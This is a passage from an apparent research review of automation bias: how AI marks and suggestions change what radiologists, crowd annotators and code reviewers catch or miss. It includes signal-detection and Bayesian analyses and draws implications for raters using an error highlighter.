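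When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference except when the AI was wrong. Anyone who screens raters on items where the highlighter is right could easily miss this difference.

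However, the gap between correct and wrong suggestions does not measure harm. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, and some radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. The test also required the exact category, but neighbouring categories can lead to the same clinical decision, so some errors might not have mattered to a patient.

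Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did include unaided reading in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, each X-ray was labeled "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly by an AI program, but one of the researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong.

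In the sessions with labels, the researchers told the radiologists either that the AI result would stay on file or that it would not be saved. In one of these sessions, a box also marked the suspicious region on each "abnormal" X-ray. The table gives the estimated error rates on the 12 wrongly labelled X-rays.

| Session | Missed cancers (4 X-rays labelled "normal") | Unneeded follow-up (8 X-rays labelled "abnormal") |
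|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels led these radiologists into errors they had not made alone. The session without AI always came first, but having already seen the X-rays should, if anything, have made the later sessions easier. When the labels were correct, the radiologists did better than without AI.

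There is much less evidence on boxes and record-keeping. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, because a sixth had doubted the cover story. Five people judging four X-rays make 20 decisions, so the 12-point drop in missed cancers in the session with boxes amounts to two or three decisions. That session was also always last. Still, the drop is interesting because these cancers had no boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the "normal" ones.

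The radiologists also ordered fewer unneeded scans when they believed the AI result would be deleted, although the difference was only about two decisions out of 40. Perhaps they were less willing to contradict the AI when its result would be kept on record. Raters could feel the same about a tool that logs whether they agree with its suggestions.

### A commercial tool that missed cancers

Both of these experiments used invented wrong suggestions, but a pilot study from July 2026 used a commercial product's real mistakes. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to interpret mammograms without AI, and again with it six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers the AI had missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers was 71%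 without AI and 39% with it.

The readers did better with AI on normal mammograms that it had falsely marked, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. As in the 2004 CAD experiment, readers with the software recalled fewer women both with and without cancer. The odds of recall fell by roughly 74% for the missed cancers and 58% for the falsely marked normal cases, so a general reluctance to recall could account for much, though perhaps not all, of the drop for the missed cancers.

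It seems odd that false marks would lead readers to recall fewer women, but the tool's scores may explain it. The tool gave each mark a score and showed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. With AI, only two did, although the tool displayed three marks, two scoring 35% and one 10%. The low scores may have reassured readers that the marked regions were probably harmless. A highlighter that displays confidence scores could likewise lead raters to dismiss a correct suspicion.

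More accurate software doesn't make readers any more likely to catch the cancers it misses, but it can still increase the total they detect because it misses fewer. In this test set, the tool had missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on those cancers, they miss about 11 more per 100, and their rate on the other 65 would have to rise by 17 points to compensate. If the tool missed only 10 in 100, the same drop would lead readers to miss about three more, and a gain of less than four points on the other 90 would make up for it.

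### Readers drawn towards the machine's threshold

Readers can also adopt the machine's general tendency to flag cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists read them, two to a case, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system's marks and scores. If either reader flagged a case, two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman.

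| Who judged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody had told the study radiologists how common cancer was in the set, but they probably noticed that it was far more common than usual and became more willing to recall patients. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening. With the AI, the radiologists moved towards its lower sensitivity and higher specificity. They caught 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had caught without it.

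With AI, the radiologists also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The odds of recall fell by 30% for women with cancer and by 67% for healthy women, so the radiologists became more reluctant to recall women but also better at telling the two groups apart. Some of this change might come from seeing the mammograms a second time, since they always did the reading with AI last.

The result shows the danger of using a tool on a new set of cases. When the AI flagged nothing in this set, the woman had cancer about a quarter of the time (118 of 482 cases). In ordinary screening, if six women in 1,000 have cancer, about one in 500 of the cases the AI left unflagged would be cancer. A highlighter tuned on ordinary chatbot answers would become similarly misleading on a batch of answers chosen for their difficulty.

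### Screening programmes in Sweden and Germany

The best evidence for AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) summarises the trial's results. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

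Finding more cancers is a clear benefit only if some of the additional ones would have caused harm. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, and its latest results show 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which showed that AI support was not appreciably worse by the trial's standard but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

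Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

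These results come from a randomised trial and are much better than any that CAD produced in a clinic. But MASAI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram as well as what they saw on the image. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, whereas two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. The radiologists also saw the risk scores, and the software added marks to the higher-risk mammograms.

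Sorting the mammograms could have raised detection by itself. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to recall patients more readily when they know a list contains many cancers, and less readily when they know it contains few. To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would have to keep the scores and the number of readers the same and hide the marks from some of the radiologists. In MASAI, the marks might have added to the gain, made no difference, or even led radiologists to miss some cancers, with the sorting more than making up for the loss.

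In Germany's PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, two radiologists still read every mammogram. The study covered more than 460,000 women, about 261,000 of them with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the study was not randomised. The researchers adjusted statistically for the resulting differences between the groups.

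The German software labelled mammograms it rated clearly normal from the start, but it showed no marks at first. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the region marked, and the radiologist could reconsider. Limiting marks to these cases avoids most of the false marks that CAD users learned to ignore. However, the "normal" labels were visible before the radiologist made a judgement, so they could reassure a radiologist about a cancer that the software had missed.

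## How a mark changes searching and deciding

Readers who see marks could miss more of the unmarked cancers for three reasons. The marks may draw the eye, so that readers examine less of the image or stop searching too soon (narrowed search). Readers may look at a cancer, notice that the software left it unmarked and decide that it is harmless (false reassurance). Or the software may make readers less willing to recall any patient, whether or not the image is marked (general reluctance).

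The difference matters for design because telling raters to trust their own judgement might help those who noticed an error and then dismissed it, but can't help those who never read the passage. The explanations also predict different results.

| Explanation | Where the reader looks | Correctly marked cancers | Unmarked cancers | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed search | Less at unmarked areas | Readers catch more | Readers miss more, without having examined them | Little change |
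| False reassurance | At the cancer, as before | No loss | Readers miss more, after examining them | Fewer when there are no marks |
| General reluctance | No change | Readers miss more | Readers miss more | Fewer, with or without marks |

More than one of these may be at work in the same reader, so the evidence rarely points to one alone.

### Searching less of the image

Psychologists can test narrowed search in the laboratory, where they control what there is to find. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, inserted a cancer into some normal mammograms and taught volunteers to recognise it. Without marks, 24 volunteers missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% did. They also passed normal images faster when cancers were rare. In earlier eye-tracking work on rare targets, most misses happened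 because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target.

Another 24 volunteers then searched with a red box that was supposed to mark the cancer. In the main condition they saw 5,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. The box surrounded the cancer on 60 of these, was in the wrong place on 20 and was absent on 20. The volunteers missed 5.6% of the correctly marked cancers, 14.8% of those with a box elsewhere and 25.8% of those with no box. The last figure is well above the 10.2% that the first group had missed without marks.

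The response times are consistent with a narrowed search. The second group took an average of 0.67 seconds to pass a normal image with no box, compared with 0.93 seconds in the first group. A general reluctance to report cancer doesn't fit the results well, because the second group reported a cancer on 2.0% of normal images with no box, compared with only 0.2% in the first group. However, the groups were different people, and the second had far more practice, which could explain some of its speed.

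A missing box did more harm than a misplaced one, which suggests that the main problem was not boxes distracting volunteers from the cancer. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer, or about one in 190, so the volunteers had good reason to move on quickly when they saw no box.

The order reversed when Kunar and colleagues had volunteers look for masses of many shapes, with cancers still rare. Volunteers with marks missed 24.4% of cancers when a box was elsewhere on the image and 16.3% when there was no box, while a separate group without marks missed 20.0%. This time the volunteers with marks were also much readier to report something. They raised a false alarm on 32% of normal images without a box, compared with 13% in the unaided group. They may have missed fewer cancers on images without a box simply because they reported more of everything, so the lower miss rate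 is not enough to conclude that the system did no harm on those images.

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe had found a similar loss on unmarked targets in 2012, when they asked people to look for a letter T among Ls. They also tracked eye movements and found that people with marks looked at a smaller part of the display than people without them.

Few studies have measured how marks change where readers look, as *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out. In one that did, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 looking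 at the area of the cancer.

These radiologists searched less of the image when it was marked, but they took about 30 seconds per examination with or without the marks. There was no sign that the marks brought their eyes to the cancer sooner. Their accuracy improved, with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random normal case, rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Looking at less of the image is therefore not a fault in itself. It saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but the reader risks missing cancers that the AI left unmarked.

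In the Nottingham pilot study, eye tracking showed that when the AI missed a cancer, readers paused their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). Taib interprets this as readers putting less effort into the search when the AI failed to mark the right area (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). That may be so, but a 6% drop in the pause rate seems too small to explain why readers' sensitivity to these cancers fell by nearly half. The rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer.

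### Seeing a cancer and dismissing it

Wrong AI advice can evidently cause many errors even after a reader has finished searching, when an incomplete search can't explain them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists made a first reading and then saw an AI recommendation that was sometimes deliberately wrong. In 61 of 180 readings with wrong advice (33.9%), the radiologists abandoned a correct first impression for the AI's answer. When they saw the AI's advice from the start, they gave its wrong answer in 36.1% of readings. The rates are not strictly comparable, since some errors in the second figure would have happened without the advice.

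The rate was lower in a pathology experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Narrowed search is a less natural explanation for these reversals, because the task involves judging an amount more than finding a hidden object. Time pressure didn't make the reversals more common, but the experts gave the AI's figure more weight when hurried. More experienced experts relied on it less.

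Both experiments tested explicit advice. A missing mark is subtler, because the software offers no opinion on that spot. The best evidence that readers still treat a missing mark as an opinion comes from observing them at work. Alberdi and colleagues quote a reader whom Mark Hartswood's team had observed using CAD: "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The software had marked the spot, so the reader leaned towards recall. The same observers saw other readers use a missing mark as a reason not to recall. The product's label warned against this, but a warning works only if readers notice when they are doing it, and much of an expert's skill is pattern recognition that they can't put into words.

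The trial's feature-level results, described earlier, are also consistent with this. Readers became more suspicious of spots they would have examined anyway, so they were using the software to diagnose as well as to search.

### Separating ability from willingness

Sensitivity and specificity often move in opposite directions, which makes it hard to tell whether readers have become worse at recognising cancer or just more reluctant to recall. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each mammogram gives the reader an overall level of suspicion, which can be written as a number. The numbers for normal cases form a bell curve, and the numbers for cancers form a second bell curve of the same width, centred at a higher value. The curves overlap because some normal breasts look suspicious and some cancers look harmless.

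The reader recalls every woman whose number exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false recalls but more missed cancers. The reader's discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold measured from the midpoint between the centres. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, and a positive one means the reader leans towards not recalling.

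Both can be worked out from sensitivity and specificity. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers without CAD had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 86%. Since z(0.68) is 0.47 and z(0.14) is −1.08, their discriminability was about 1.55 and their criterion about 0.31. Readers with CAD had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 90%, so their discriminability was about 1.33 and their criterion about 0.62. Readers with CAD were somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal cases and leaned twice as strongly against recall.

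If the readers without CAD had kept their discriminability of 1.55 but raised their threshold until they passed 90% of normal cases, they would have caught about 60% of the cancers. The higher threshold therefore accounts for roughly half of the fall in cancers caught from 68% to 52%, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest.

This split depends heavily on the specificities used, and the paper's tables imply values nearer 93% and 88%. With those values, discriminability is nearly the same with CAD (1.54) as without it (1.62), and the higher threshold explains most of the fall. The criterion shifts with either set of values.

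Pooling all the cases also hides which ones the shift affected. The same calculation can be done separately for images with marks only in the wrong places and for images with no marks, but not for correctly marked cancers, because there are no correctly marked normal cases to compare them with.

| Images | d′ without CAD | d′ with CAD | c without CAD | c with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only in the wrong places (11 cancers, 12 normal) | 1.54 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
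| No marks (9 cancers, 18 normal) | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

On wrongly marked images, readers with CAD could tell cancers from normal cases about as well as readers without it, but their threshold was 0.30 higher. We would expect both results from general reluctance. On unmarked images the threshold rose by more (0.54), as we would expect if a blank printout also reassured readers. Readers with CAD were also worse at telling cancers from normal cases on unmarked images, which suggests that they searched those images less thoroughly.

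The evidence is too weak to conclude that all three explanations are correct. The second row is based on nine cancers, four of which were probably invisible. Without those four, the fall in discriminability shrinks from about 0.33 to 0.16, although most of the rise in the threshold remains. The two groups also consisted of different people. Averaging across readers with different thresholds makes discriminability look lower than it is for any one of them.

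CAD may raise the threshold for recall even if readers never withdraw a suspicion because a mark is missing. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who is unsure about a case, and knows the marks are coming, may lean towards "no recall" at first and rely on the software to flag a problem. The reader then reconsiders if the software marks the spot, and otherwise keeps the first decision. This reader has followed the instructions, but the decision has depended on the software's output, and a log of changed decisions would not show this.

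### A message beside the image

A mark on an image draws attention to a place and conveys the software's opinion about the case. If the harm comes only from drawing attention, it should disappear when the software gives its opinion without marking a place. Francesca Patterson and Melina Kunar tested this in *The message matters* (2024) by replacing the overlaid marks with a short message beside the mammogram.

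Four experiments each had 36 to 39 participants, none of them medical experts. Each participant judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software raised an alert on 20 of the 30 images with cancer and on 90 of the 270 normal images. The alert was "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, one group saw a message only on images with an alert. The other group saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on those without an alert.

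The participants still followed the software. They reported more cancers on normal images that had an alert and, overall, missed more cancers on images that didn't. The gap in misses was larger when every image carried a message, so an explicit all-clear seems to influence people more than no message. This is a reason to be wary of labels such as "no issues found" in feedback tools.

In signal detection terms, the alert had a very large effect on the criterion, which is how much evidence participants wanted before reporting a cancer, but no significant overall effect on discriminability. This happened without a mark on the image to attract their eyes, so a cue can cause over-reliance without indicating a location.

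This doesn't show that marking a location is harmless, because Patterson and Kunar had no group with overlaid marks and so can't say whether messages cause less over-reliance than marks do. They also had no group without any software, so the extra misses on images without an alert may come more from the software helping on the other images than from it doing harm on these. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on some images, participants unexpectedly missed more of the cancers with the message than of those without it. The researchers had no good explanation, and the pattern did not recur when the same wording appeared alongside "Cancer Not Likely".

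Other experiments suggest that attention still plays a part. Patterson and Kunar describe earlier work in which overlaid marks influenced people who had been asked to ignore them. However, people have some control over this influence. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that a mild warning about the software's errors made no difference, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance.

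### When a missing mark is good evidence

Some shifts of this kind are reasonable rather than biased. In the message experiments, 18% of the images with an alert contained a cancer, compared with 5% of those without an alert. Someone who required the same amount of evidence in both cases would have ignored useful information.

The same holds for text. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in a batch are wrong, and that the highlighter marks 80% of the wrong sentences and 10% of the right ones. Of 1,000 sentences, 100 are wrong, and the highlighter marks 80 of them and leaves 20. It also marks 90 of the 900 right sentences and leaves 810. So

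P(wrong, if unmarked) = 20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%

P(wrong, if marked) = 80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

Almost half of the marked sentences contain an error, compared with about one in 41 unmarked sentences. A rater who is short on time should start with the marked sentences and may be right to skim the rest.

A missing mark should also affect a sentence that the rater already doubts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sentence is wrong change by the factor

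P(no mark, if wrong) / P(no mark, if right) = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

If the rater thought the sentence was as likely to be wrong as right, the odds of an error fall from 1 to 0.22, a probability of 18%. Whether to report it then depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false report. If it is four times as bad, reporting is worthwhile only above 20%, so the rater should let this sentence pass. Alberdi and colleagues similarly argue that telling people who read mammograms to ignore missing marks altogether could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that readers who obeyed would make worse decisions.

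This calculation depends on two assumptions that a rater usually can't check. The first is that, among wrong sentences, the highlighter's misses are unrelated to the rater's own evidence. Suppose the 100 errors consist of 80 wrong facts and 20 faulty inferences, and the highlighter marks 78 of the wrong facts but only two of the faulty inferences. It still finds 80% of errors overall, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how rarely it catches faulty inferences. It marks 10% of them, the same share as for right sentences, so a rater who suspects a faulty inference learns nothing from a missing mark and should stay at 50% instead of dropping to 18%.

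Mammography had a similar problem, because the cancers that CAD missed tended to be the ones that readers also found hard. A missing mark is therefore least informative when a reader has a faint suspicion about a difficult case. Agreement between reader and software is also less reassuring when both tend to miss the same cases. If a rater working alone misses 40% of errors and the highlighter misses 20%, both will miss 8% of errors if their misses are independent, but 20% if the rater also misses every error that the highlighter misses.

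Experience may not teach raters to allow for this. Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers most easily learn to recognise the software's failures where their own judgement is reliable, and so where they need help least, because those are the failures they can see.

The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer starts collecting feedback on harder questions, where 30% of the sentences are wrong and the highlighter marks only half of those, though it still marks 10% of the right ones. Of 1,000 sentences, 780 are unmarked, and 150 of those are wrong (19%, up from 2.4%). The screen looks much the same, and a rater who keeps using the old rule will pass many more errors.

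Radiologists face the same risk when a supplier updates its software. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook such a change if they are used to AI performing well. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of its own cases.

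## Whether the same pattern appears in text and code

The closest text equivalent of a mammography reader study is an experiment with crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) controlled how useful the highlights were and included a group that saw plain text. Good highlights made workers faster but not reliably more accurate, and poor ones sometimes made them less accurate.

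### Highlights of controlled quality

The workers answered simple questions about documents, such as whether an abstract described a study of older adults, whether it involved technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The highlights marked evidence for the answer rather than suspected errors, so they were closer to the relevance highlights in DxHF than to CAD marks.

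Other crowd workers had supplied the highlights, and two researchers graded them as useful if they could help someone reach the right answer. The rest gave no help or pointed towards the wrong answer. The experiment had 1,337 workers in six groups. In four groups, 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the documents, respectively, had useful highlights. A fifth group saw a blend of all the highlights for each document, and the sixth saw no highlights.

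When every highlight was useful, the median time per Amazon review fell from 15.6 seconds to 9.5, while median accuracy stayed at 94%. Accuracy on the technology question also stayed at 67%. On the question about older adults, it rose from 67% to 78%, but the difference was not significant.

A follow-up used long abstracts, six to a page, with useful highlights on 83% of them. Highlights reduced the median time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and accuracy again did not change. This comparison may understate the benefit of the highlights, because 41% of the workers assigned to the highlighted version took the task, compared with 23% of those assigned to plain text. Workers who accepted six long abstracts without help were probably more committed than average.

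Misleading highlights did some harm, though it is hard to tell how much. On the technology question, the workers' F1 score was 0.72 with plain text and between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on the group, on documents with misleading highlights. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found, and its maximum is 1.) The gap probably overstates the harm because the two figures cover different sets of documents.

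On the Amazon reviews, workers who saw useful highlights on 33% of the documents were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one whose highlights were all useless. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them and looked elsewhere in the text. Workers who saw useful highlights on a third of the documents had more reason to keep following the highlights.

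The explanation is plausible, but the accuracy result comes from one easy dataset. On the technology question, the only significant difference was that the group with 0% useful highlights did worse than the group with 100%.

The researchers also tried highlights from three language-processing models of the time, between 18% and 62% of which were useful. F1 was lower with each model's highlights than with plain text on all three questions, although individual workers' accuracy did not differ significantly. Current models would do much better, but one weakness may persist. A model that looked for evidence of social technology would highlight something even in an unrelated paper, and a highlighter set to look for errors could also highlight something in a response that has none.

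### Suggested labels and agreement

Suggested labels can change the answers annotators give. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected about 7,000 annotations from 350 people. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

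The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree. The ranges cover the three forms of display.

| Votes needed | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted on the form. The display format made little difference to simple-majority agreement.

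A majority vote can magnify a cue's influence on individuals. Suppose each annotator chooses a suggested label with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five choose it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is about 41% when p is 0.45 and 84% when p is 0.70. A rise of 25 percentage points in individual acceptance would therefore be enough to produce the rise of more than 40 points in the first row. The formula is too simple to fit the whole table. It gives only 2% and 17% for unanimous agreement, presumably because some suggestions were obviously right and others were not.

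Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with the majority label from human annotators. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. The theme "Basing decisions on data" appeared four times without suggestions, making it one of the rarest, and 19 times when annotators saw the suggestions as plain text.

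The annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did not fail more of the test questions that checked whether they understood the task, so inattention is not an obvious explanation for their agreement with the model.

It is harder to say whether the labels got worse. There was no answer key for these themes, and people working alone agreed with one another only weakly or moderately. They had 20 themes to keep in mind, so a suggestion might have reminded them of one they had overlooked. On the other hand, Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed more closely with Llama, another language model, than either did with the unaided human majority. The two models may share an interpretation of the themes that differs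 from most people's, in which case the suggestions replaced people's interpretation with the models'.

Suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interview transcripts, sometimes with GPT-4's choices shown as highlighted text with topic names. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the highlights. They also worked faster with the highlights, at 225 words per minute instead of 96.

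An earlier stage of the same study is closer to the problem of unmarked errors. Two of the experts listed topics unaided and ended with 27. The other two started from a list by GPT-4 and ended with 12, mostly merging or deleting its topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance. With two people on each side, the difference between the pairs could easily reflect their habits, but the experts thought the five missing topics important enough to include.

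Comparing the same people with and without assistance avoids that problem. In *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social-media comments about housing, first alone and then by correcting a language model's labels. In the second round, the annotators agreed with one another much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so a change in the comments is an unlikely cause. Practice could explain some of the extra agreement, since the assisted round came second.

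Model suggestions do not always make annotators' labels converge, though. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, studied FrameNet annotation, which labels words by the kind of situation they evoke. People who worked with a model's suggestions used a more diverse set of labels than people working alone, and covered about as much of the text. FrameNet has a very large set of categories, so the suggestions may have included some that the annotators would not have thought of.

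### Correcting a suggested answer

When the right answer is known, researchers can tell whether people accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but they had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong figures.

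Half of the annotators had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also made fewer false objections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression with controls showed no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the threshold for objecting without making people worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI's errors. This is accurate but doesn't address the overall quality of the labels, which did not fall in this experiment.

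Annotators did about equally well on the last seven tables whether the AI had been right or wrong on all of the first three, so a few planted errors at the start of a session may not be enough to make raters careful. A bonus for the most accurate 10% also had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the task was hard however much people tried.

Annotators' attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey about a week before the task, mattered more. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

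However, the experiment's mix of cases favoured the sceptics. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, being generally inclined to reject its figures could have lowered accuracy. This result therefore doesn't justify recruiting only sceptical raters.

Annotators in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of wrong digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A rater who checks a highlighted claim against a source might similarly catch a wrong number but miss a faulty inference. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, though, so the 31% may be due more to the difficulty of the rules than to the AI's influence.

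### Code reviews that list some of the faults

Code allows a better test of partial marking because researchers can plant faults and see which ones the machine finds. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit. They started the rest from a review that listed every planted fault and was presented as the work of an automated tool.

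ChatGPT's reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked from scratch. Those who started from the reviews kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and reported few of the planted faults it had missed.

This resembles the loss on unmarked cancers, but the totals don't establish one. If the developers kept every listed fault, they found roughly 8 of the other 58 in every 100, or 14%. What matters is how many of those 58 they would have found alone, and that depends on how many of the listed faults they would have found:

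| Listed faults found without help | Unlisted faults found without help | Unlisted faults found with ChatGPT's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 28% | 14% |
| 100% | 14% | 14% |

Each row gives a total of about 50% without help. The figures are rough because they combine an average with a median. The last row shows no loss because, in that case, ChatGPT listed only faults that the developers would have found anyway. The true loss is probably between the extremes in the table, but the comparison would need separate results for listed and unlisted faults.

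The locations of the comments give more direct evidence of a narrower search. Across 24 reviews in each condition, developers who worked from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but reviewers with the same starting point tended to comment on the same places, which makes a second reviewer less valuable.

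Starting from ChatGPT's review raised the average number of problems reported from 7.7 to 11.8, but two outside developers rated ChatGPT's additional points as less serious than the planted faults. ChatGPT missed some of the planted faults, including a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Reviewers did not save time either, since even with the complete list the median review took 50 minutes, compared with 37 from scratch, though the difference was not significant.

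Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their study may be too small. They estimated that ChatGPT's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted fault, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about half the odds to twice the odds. The experiment used GPT-4, and current models would list far more than 42% of these faults. As with newer mammography software, that would leave fewer faults for the reviewer to miss, regardless of how the list affected their attention.

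On real code changes, ChatGPT covered even less of what human reviewers noticed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared its comments with those of human reviewers on 179 proposed changes and found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points the humans had raised. It also raised many that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. Because ChatGPT and the humans found largely different problems, a team could benefit considerably from using both, provided that the human reviewers kept looking for problems themselves.

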